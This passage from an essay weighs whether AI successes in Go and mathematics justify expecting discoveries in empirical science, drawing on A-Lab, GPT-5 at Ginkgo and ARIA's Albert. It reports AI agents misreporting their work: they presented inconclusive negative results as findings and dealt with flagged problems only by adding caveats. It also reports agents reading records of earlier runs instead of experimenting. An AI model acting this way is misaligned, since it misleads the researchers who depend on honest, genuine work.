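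Leeman and colleagues examined all the claimed products and concluded that none was new. They found at least one serious problem with 35 of the 36 the team had classed as full successes. For 24 of them, a disordered version was already known and there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted. For 18, the fit to the X-ray data was too poor to rely on. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software's refinement was at the level of a complete novice. Ceder replied that a person could certainly do better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

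In January 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. The team says that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". The word no longer appears in the paper's title. The team also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The team confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, found the other four inconclusive, and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

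The critics were therefore right about novelty, the paper's main attraction. The remaining claim, that the robots usually made what they set out to make, depends partly on a generous definition of success. The team counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the predicted ordered crystal or a partly disordered version, even if other compounds make up much of the sample.

### A measurement as a verifier

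The X-ray instrument probably recorded the patterns accurately. The mistakes came from the software that interpreted them, which in a closed-loop laboratory is part of the verifier.

Suppose one recipe in 20 makes a new compound, and the software recognises 90 per cent of these but also reports a new compound in 10 per cent of the other samples. Out of 1,000 recipes, it will report 45 real discoveries and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of the rewards will go to recipes that made nothing new. Repeating the measurement won't help if the software makes the same mistake each time, and training will make the system more likely to propose the recipes that cause the mistake.

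Finding A-Lab's errors took specialists who knew which similar compounds already existed, and the paper was corrected more than two years after it was published. A laboratory can reduce such errors by using several kinds of instrument, since two methods are less likely than one to fail on the same sample. For example, an electron microscope with an X-ray detector can identify the elements in a sample. But if the sample is a mixture of powders, such methods often give only its average composition.

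### GPT-5 and a glowing protein

Some measurements are much easier to interpret. *Cell-free protein synthesis* makes proteins without living cells, by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria, plus sugars, salts and other ingredients. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for a cheaper recipe in an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The protein they chose glows green, so an instrument could estimate how much protein a mixture had produced from its brightness.

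GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate typically held 78 recipes, with four copies of each. A program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, waited for about 20 hours and sent the measurements back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 recipes and 580 plates.

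The best previous recipe cost $1,676 per litre of mixture and produced 2.4 grams of protein per litre, so each gram cost $698. GPT-5's cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram, 40 per cent less, because it produced 27 per cent more protein per litre and the mixture cost about 23 per cent less. The researchers retested the most promising recipes in fresh reactions, so a lucky first reading is unlikely to explain the result.

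However, not all of the improvement came from GPT-5. After the third round, people switched to a different DNA design, improved the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous best recipe. Results improved a lot in the fourth round, and it is hard to say how much each change contributed. But GPT-5 had suggested several of that recipe's important ingredients before it saw the paper, which is good evidence that it could apply some of the biochemistry.

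Real experiments are also noisy, whereas replaying the same moves in Go always gives the same result. In the first round, according to GPT-5's notes, identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40 per cent. People changed some of the ingredient solutions so that the robots could dispense them more precisely, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. Even then, a researcher would need about 180 copies of each recipe to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent improvement.

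The small wells were also an imperfect guide to larger containers. GPT-5's cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in a test tube but 0.29 in the wells. Another recipe produced the same amount in a tube but 0.72 in the wells. OpenAI attributes such differences mainly to oxygen and mixing. So even an experiment with real chemicals is only a model if the aim is to make protein in a larger container. OpenAI also notes that the team tested only one protein, so the savings may not carry over to others.

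### Twenty-one experiments a day

The table compares these laboratories with AlphaZero's training on Go. The last column shows how long each laboratory would take to run as many trials as AlphaZero played games.

| System | Trials | Trials per day | Time for 21 million trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games in 34 hours | about 15 million | 34 hours |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | 29,527 recipes in six months | about 160 | about 350 years |
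| A-Lab | 353 recipes in 17 days | 21 | about 2,700 years |

A company could build more laboratories, and a thousand copies of A-Lab would need less than three years. But some reactions take hours no matter how many robots there are, and each trial uses up materials. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate.

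Counting trials exaggerates the gap, because an experiment can reveal more than a game. A game of Go supplies one result, while an X-ray pattern can show which unwanted compounds formed during a reaction. A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds. When a new recipe produced compounds the lab had already seen, it could predict the rest of the route without heating the sample again. This cut the number of recipes worth testing by up to 80 per cent.

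Still, no laboratory can start with random recipes and improve over millions of attempts, as AlphaZero did from random moves, so the system has to start with knowledge of what is likely to work. A-Lab got most of its successes from recipes modelled on published ones, and GPT-5 had learned biochemistry from human writing before its first experiment.

Simulators also remain useful for deciding what to test, because they are much faster than experiments. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) reports that ElementsClaw, a Chinese AI system, screened 2.4 million crystal structures in the equivalent of 28 hours on one graphics chip. It predicted 68,000 possible superconductors. The researchers have made four and confirmed that they superconduct, at temperatures of up to 6.5 kelvin. At A-Lab's 2023 pace, with about six recipes tried per target, attempting all 68,000 would take about 55 years.

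### More ideas than anyone can test

Many scientists say they already have this problem. A September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

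With 637 people, chance could shift these figures by about four percentage points either way. Recruitment through online panels is a bigger concern, because it may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. The survey also can't show how many of the untested hypotheses are worth testing. A backlog could grow because AI produces more good ideas or because it makes mediocre ones easier to produce.

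Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google and a lead author of the study, told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

### Virtual worlds with hidden rules

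One way to test whether an AI system chooses experiments well is to put it in a simulator whose rules it doesn't know. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, did this at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. They built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. They gave each one about five rules that differed from Earth's, so that a model couldn't simply recall the answers.

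The system, Albert, uses a language model in separate roles to propose hypotheses, pick the most useful one to test, and run the experiment with three to six virtual instruments. Albert submits a theory within 24 hours. Other models count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains, and people check many of the results.

Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world of cause and effect, it found every rule with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. It found no more than three rules in any other world with either model. These scores probably understate what Albert could do now, because OpenAI has released stronger models since the test in June.

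The scoring was generous, however. Albert lost no points for including false rules, and each score came from the best of three runs. A model with a one in three chance of working out a world on each run would succeed at least once in three runs about 70 per cent of the time.

In a separate task, Albert had to choose 40 settings for an imaginary alloy. The measurements were noisy, and every experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. When Albert could write its own programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. A real laboratory working at A-Lab's speed would need about eight days for 159 experiments and two for 35. Letting Albert write programs or remember strategies from earlier runs didn't reliably improve its scores, partly because some models built searches too large for the time and computing power available.

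When old records were accessible, some agents also tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run.

Tests like these can show whether a system designs informative experiments, notices anomalies and gives up attractive but false ideas. Because the worlds are exact domains, the researchers know the right answers and can mark a theory immediately. They also chose rules that an agent could discover with the instruments provided, whereas scientists studying nature can't be sure their instruments are sufficient. A chemist whose AI system produced three different theories in three runs would have no known rules to compare them with, and would need more experiments to find out which, if any, was right.

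## Whether success in exact domains justifies expectations about empirical discovery

AlphaZero's code could work out from the rules of Go who had won, but a chemist may need to do more experiments to choose between three theories. The table compares the nine cases on five points that affect how much a system can learn by trial and error. A target is stable if it doesn't change while people study it or act on what they find.

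| Case | Exact rules | Correct score | Cost of a trial | Known participants | Stable target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Yes | Yes, under the chosen rule set | Tiny: about 170 Go games a second on 5,000 chips | Not needed with two players | Yes |
| Formal mathematics | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one | Usually seconds | None | Yes |
| Software | Yes, apart from the program's surroundings | Only if the tests are good | Seconds to hours | Users, who may not know what they want | Mostly |
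| Diplomacy and cooperative games | Yes | Yes | Low with copies, high with people | No | No, conventions vary |
| Protein folding | No | Yes, where a measured structure exists | About $100,000 per measured structure | None | Yes |
| Materials | Known, but too hard to apply in full | Approximate until someone makes a sample | Hours to calculate, up to months to make | None | Yes |
| Physics | Exact within a theory | Yes for calculations; new laws need measurements | A few dollars to calculate, sometimes billions to measure | None | Yes |
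| Society | No | Depends on whose welfare counts | Low in simulation, years in reality | No | No |
| Automated laboratories | Not needed | Only if software reads the measurements correctly | Hours, plus materials | None | Yes |

No single property of a domain determines whether AI can make discoveries in it. Protein folding had no exact rules that a computer could use, but AlphaFold succeeded because measured structures provided a correct way to score its predictions. Diplomacy has exact rules, but DORA, which learned only through self-play, performed far worse than agents that had also learned from human games.

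Domains differ most in the time and effort it takes to discover an error. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that a proof checker returns a result within seconds. A density functional theory calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for a material's stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

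### The argument in full

People who expect scientific discoveries because of AlphaZero or the Riemann proof rarely write out their reasoning. It seems to go like this:

1. In exact domains, AI systems have discovered things that nobody knew.
2. They could do this because they had a certain advantage.
3. AI systems have the same advantage in empirical science, or soon will.
4. So we should expect them to make discoveries in empirical science.

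The first premise is true, and most of the disagreement is about what the advantage was. It could have been an accurate simulator, a general ability to reason, a large supply of experience with real outcomes, or a method such as search combined with learning from results. Each possibility leads to a different argument, and evidence against one may not count against the others. AlphaFold, for instance, is weak evidence for AlphaZero's method but good evidence for learning from real measurements.

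### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", the idea that a single AI system could quickly surpass the abilities of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on knowledge and specialised components that many companies would build up over time. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo Zero had become stronger within three days without using centuries of human Go knowledge.

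Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can play itself, but noted that people still took centuries to learn it. He argued that anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must now assume that the world contains many "empirical bits" that even a very fast thinker can't pick up quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like sorting or linear regression. Such tools beat people at many specific tasks, but programmers solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of them. He concluded that it was weak evidence about how soon a system could do everything.

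The result of a game of Go follows from the rules and the moves, so AlphaZero's 21 million games contained only facts already implied by the rules. AlphaZero needed only computation, which keeps getting cheaper. A chemist choosing among a thousand equally plausible theories about a reaction also needs facts from experiments. If each experiment has a yes-or-no result, nine can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 theories, so the chemist may need ten, however cleverly they think. If each takes 20 hours and depends on the one before, the work takes more than eight days.

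Ten is a small number, though, and people often have the data they need long before they understand it. Einstein explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit more than half a century after Le Verrier reported it. He drew on other physics from the intervening years, but he didn't need a new observation of Mercury. Yudkowsky's argument therefore seems strong for puzzles where the decisive measurements already exist, but it is weak for quantum gravity, where nobody has been able to make them.

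Later language models provided some evidence for each side. A fairly simple design learned chemistry, law and programming at once, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. But it learned them from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

### The same method in an approximate simulator

The most direct argument is that search and trial and error will also work in a simulator of chemistry or an economy, even if the simulator has errors.

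In a 2018 Quanta Magazine article, three researchers gave reasons to doubt that success in games would carry over to empirical problems. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington called games "a very, very unusual thing", partly because they have a clear goal. His example of a bad goal was that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to engage people on Twitter. It posted racist insults, which were very engaging, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, said simulators include enough physics for an arm to start learning but miss the details of touching surfaces, so a robot needs real practice to screw on a bottle cap. Yoshua Bengio saw a "huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and one estimated from data, especially when reality is complex.

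The statistician Leonard Savage raised an older form of this worry in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory of rational choice requires a person to consider every possible state of the world. Nobody can do that, so people analyse a *small world* that leaves out most distinctions. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away.

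Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth one point, a rotten egg in the bowl ruins everything, and washing the saucer subtracts 0.1. Breaking the sixth egg into the saucer first is then the best choice if the chance that it is rotten is between 2 and 90 per cent. This answer is exact only if the first five eggs are good. If one of them is already rotten, the cook should throw out the whole bowl, but could not learn this from any calculation about the sixth egg.

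Savage thought people couldn't plan even a game of chess by comparing every strategy in advance. AlphaZero plays very well without doing so, which shows how far approximation can go when the only obstacle is the amount of computation. But if a small world leaves out something important, more computation inside it doesn't help.

An inexact simulator can still be useful, particularly if the system can measure the world and correct itself. Suppose an error in a robot's simulator makes the robot always move 5 per cent too far. If it reaches for a cup 100 centimetres away without looking, it misses by 5 centimetres. If it then looks and corrects its position, it misses by 0.25 centimetres, and after a second correction by about 0.01 centimetres. This helps explain why simulators have worked well for control. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) cites agents that control the plasma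 in fusion reactors more precisely than controllers designed by engineers.

Human scientists also work from imperfect models, as Le Verrier did when he predicted Neptune. A system only has to be better than the people it competes with. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and others trained a model on unpublished records that included failed attempts to make crystals. The model outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds in one family, the vanadium selenites.

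These are good replies, but each success included a check against the world. Observers looked for Neptune, and chemists ran the reactions. Le Verrier predicted both Neptune and a planet near Mercury that doesn't exist, and only observation showed which prediction was right. An approximate simulator can therefore lead to discoveries, but it takes observation or experiment to show which of its results are discoveries.

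The cases mostly fit this weaker claim. Krenn's program found a design that worked on a real optical bench, where the theory is extremely accurate. GNoME produced many plausible crystals, although a search also selects for the simulator's errors. The AI Economist found a side effect of taxation that economists could look for in real records, but its tax rates depended on the researchers' assumptions about workers. Protein folding counts against the stronger claim, since DeepMind seems to have soon given up treating it like Go.

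An agent can also have blind spots of its own, as KataGo did with rings of stones. They would be harder to find in simulated chemistry, because nobody could expose them just by playing out a game.

### Better simulators

Someone who accepts all of this can still expect the gap to close as simulators improve.

The journalist Timothy Lee doubts that success in chess carries over to the real world. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he compared the chess program Stockfish, rated 3545, to Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, rated 2839. By the standard rating formula, Stockfish should score about 98 per cent of the points in a match. But Lee thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others drew the wrong lesson from chess, because the world isn't a giant chess game. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*,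 he adds that an accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data, which would mean that simulation can't be a way to avoid collecting it.

Lee's point is strongest where nobody knows the governing equations. Someone simulating an economy can learn how people respond to a tax only by studying people. The point is weaker in chemistry, where the equations are known. Microsoft's Skala improved on older approximations mainly by learning from slow, accurate calculations on small molecules, with hardly any new laboratory data. A model can also learn a great deal from real data that has already been collected, as AlphaFold showed.

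Jeen argues that simulators learned from data are at best approximately right, and can be badly wrong about situations unlike those in their training data. A search for something new tends to lead to such situations.

In one of Jeen's experiments, an agent had to learn to reach two targets using only recorded movements, from which Jeen had deleted every move to the left. A standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither target. In a related test in a simple maze, the method's estimates of its future score rose as the records became fewer and poorer, while its real scores stayed low.

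Jeen then changed the method so that it lowered the estimated value of any move missing from the records, and the agent reached both targets. This change steers an agent away from anything unfamiliar, which is sensible for a heating system but less suited to science, where a chemist looking for a new kind of superconductor wants unfamiliar candidates.

Researchers disagree about how good learned simulators could become. According to the "big world" hypothesis, which Jeen traces to Javed and Sutton, the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately. According to the "platonic representation" hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Even if networks converge, they could converge on the same mistakes. Many models of materials already agree with one another because they all learned from density functional theory.

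The roboticist Sergey Levine has a different objection, which applies even to very good substitutes for real data, such as simulations, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers. As a model becomes more capable, it gets better at distinguishing the substitute from real data. It can then learn one behavior for the simulator and another for the robot, so less of its practice carries over. Engineers can hide the differences, but that means withholding information that a capable model could have used. Levine concludes that these substitutes can supplement real data but not replace it.

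One reader replied to Levine that the question is how much real experience a learner needs. Tennis players develop most of their skill in drills and then adjust to strong opponents. Engineers can also vary the simulator so much that reality looks like one more variation. OpenAI did this in 2019 with a robot hand that learned to handle a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation. The real hand succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts at moderately scrambled cubes and 20 per cent at the hardest ones. That is impressive without any practice on a real cube, but the simulated training clearly lacked something the hand needed.

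Materials science best supports the hope for better simulators, because researchers know the governing equation and keep finding ways to approximate its solutions more accurately and with less computation. The hope is much weaker for societies, where people change their behaviour in response to what a simulator's users do. It also doesn't extend to new laws of physics, because solving Newton's equations more precisely would not have corrected them.

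### Reasoning learned from mathematics and code

A third argument is based on general reasoning and doesn't require a simulator of chemistry. AI systems became very good at mathematics and programming because computers could check their results during training. If that training also made them better at reasoning in general, they could use that ability to plan experiments and interpret measurements.

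The cleanest test would give one of two identical models extra training in mathematics and code, then compare how both perform in a laboratory. Prabhudesai and colleagues did something similar. They trained models on simulated mechanics and found that the models also improved at mathematics, but answers in both subjects are easy to check. Most other evidence compares the same models on easily checked and open-ended work. In physics, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 calculations in TheoPhysEval, while no system passed more than 27 per cent of its attempts at the research projects in FrontierPhysics.

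Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers behind the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

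The agents did all the engineering without help and suggested research directions close to those the authors had chosen. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent, even though their papers had not met their own standard. AI reviewers had warned them about many of the problems, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

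The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These scores are probably less random than most conference reviews, because the reviewers knew the subject unusually well and were confident in their scores. Experiments at NeurIPS suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

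Poor simulators can't explain these failures, because an experiment in AI research is usually a program, so the agents could run as many as their budget allowed and see real results. They mainly struggled to judge which experiments were worth running and when the evidence was good enough. A chemist has to make the same judgements with fewer and slower experiments.

Two projects are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and both companies have since released much stronger models. But more recent results suggest that the difference remains. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated newer models for METR, a nonprofit that had earlier found that the length of task models could complete was doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains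 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap also appears in ordinary work at AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure from its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from how the companies chose and measured their tasks.

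*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Researchers have only just begun to measure open-ended work, and would need to repeat the same test over time, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Even if the gap is growing, models could be improving rapidly at both kinds of task, but faster at those a computer can mark.

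The gap may exist because scientific discoveries are hard to score automatically. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on self-play with language models and found it concentrated in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. The survey describes designing a reward that captures the novelty or impact of a scientific discovery as an unsolved problem.

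One option is to let another AI model judge the work. Yu and colleagues tested this on 150 examples designed to reveal whether a judge prefers answers for their length, formatting or confident tone. GPT-5.1 preferred the better answer 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and 75 per cent of the time when given a written list of criteria. The criteria helped, but writing them requires knowing what a good answer looks like, and perhaps nobody knows that for a new kind of discovery.

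A model can also train on its own answers, treating the ones it selects as if they were correct. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 45.3 to 50.6 on mathematics tests in three rounds. Further rounds brought little improvement or lowered the model's scores, probably because its mistakes accumulated in the training data.

Bisht and colleagues add that science sometimes needs an idea that most experts would reject, and that training models to give answers people prefer may make such ideas rarer. They asked 12 leading models from four companies to propose hypotheses in two natural sciences and got proposals that were similar in meaning. They also cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, in which language models in simulated discovery tasks could extend known results but consistently missed signs that a hypothesis was wrong.

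GPT-5 did make useful choices in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, but it had also read a great deal of biochemistry, so its training in mathematics and code may not explain them. The evidence so far favours a limited form of the argument. Models can bring calculation, programming and much background knowledge to an empirical project, and this already speeds up scientists' work. But success in exact domains doesn't seem to automatically bring skill at choosing questions or knowing when to abandon an idea.

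### Learning from real experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make a fourth argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that accepts much of what the doubters say. They concede that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in reality. Language models covered far more subjects by learning from human writing, but they lack much of AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to combine that breadth with the ability to discover, by learning from the results of their own actions in the world.

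Such an agent would learn over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. It could operate a telescope or a robotic arm, and its rewards would come from the measured results of its actions rather than from a person's opinion of its plan. It would also build a model of the world, use it to plan, and correct it whenever a prediction was wrong.

The best argument in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is that an agent trained on human reasoning can inherit human mistakes. An agent that had learned only from people's reasoning 300 years ago might have treated Newton's mechanics as final. To improve on it, the agent would have needed to make predictions and compare them with observations. Without such testing, the paper says, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

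Their examples also show how hard it is to find a good reward. To reduce global warming, they suggest rewarding an agent according to measured carbon dioxide levels. One part per million of carbon dioxide in the air weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so a policy that cut a year's emissions by 100 million tonnes would lower the concentration by at most 0.013 parts per million. Natural variation changes the yearly increase by around 0.5 parts per million, so an agent could learn almost nothing about the policy from that measurement.

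Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a system that searches for stronger materials based on measurements from a materials simulator, which would bring back the model error that real experience was supposed to remove. For a health assistant, they suggest signals such as resting heart rate, but beta blockers lower a person's heart rate without making them fitter. They propose using users' feedback to adjust the reward when it goes wrong. This would help if users notice the problem, but many effects on health take years to appear.

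The other difficulty is how quickly a system can gain experience. Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof as an early sign of the "era of experience" because it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more. It could do this because it works in an exact domain, where Lean checks proofs quickly and correctly. A laboratory like A-Lab, which tested about 21 recipes a day, gains experience far more slowly.

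*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* starts from a similar premise but reaches a less optimistic forecast. It argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need for it. More efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because in most cases the data doesn't exist yet. To generate it, companies would have to deploy AI systems widely in the real world, which would be slow and very expensive.

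AI systems have one large advantage over people here, which is that they can share what they learn quickly. If one robot learns that a certain powder clogs its funnel, every copy can be updated the same day, so a thousand laboratories could train a single model. But more laboratories don't make a slow reaction faster, and many of the scientists in Google's survey already said their main bottleneck had moved towards stages such as experiments.

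Several of the cases support learning from real outcomes. AlphaFold learned from measured structures. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots found a cheaper way to make a protein. Game-playing agents cooperated better with people after learning from records of human play. Forecasting bots now do about as well as professional forecasters on questions resolved by real events. But real outcomes may not show what someone wants to know, such as how much revenue a tax would have raised at its old rate.

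Learning from experience also requires a willingness to believe observations that contradict accepted theory. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that accepted theory ruled out for crystals. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have rejected it because it contradicted nearly everything in the scientific literature. Many scientists dismissed it for years before accepting that atoms can form ordered patterns that never exactly repeat. Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011.

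An automated laboratory could have recorded the pattern Shechtman saw, but it would have learned nothing if its software had dismissed measurements that no known structure could explain. A-Lab's software made the opposite mistake and reported new compounds where the samples contained familiar ones. Making a system quicker to reject surprising results would reduce errors like A-Lab's, but it could also make the system miss a discovery like Shechtman's. Further experiments can usually distinguish a discovery from an error, if the system or the people running it decide to run them.
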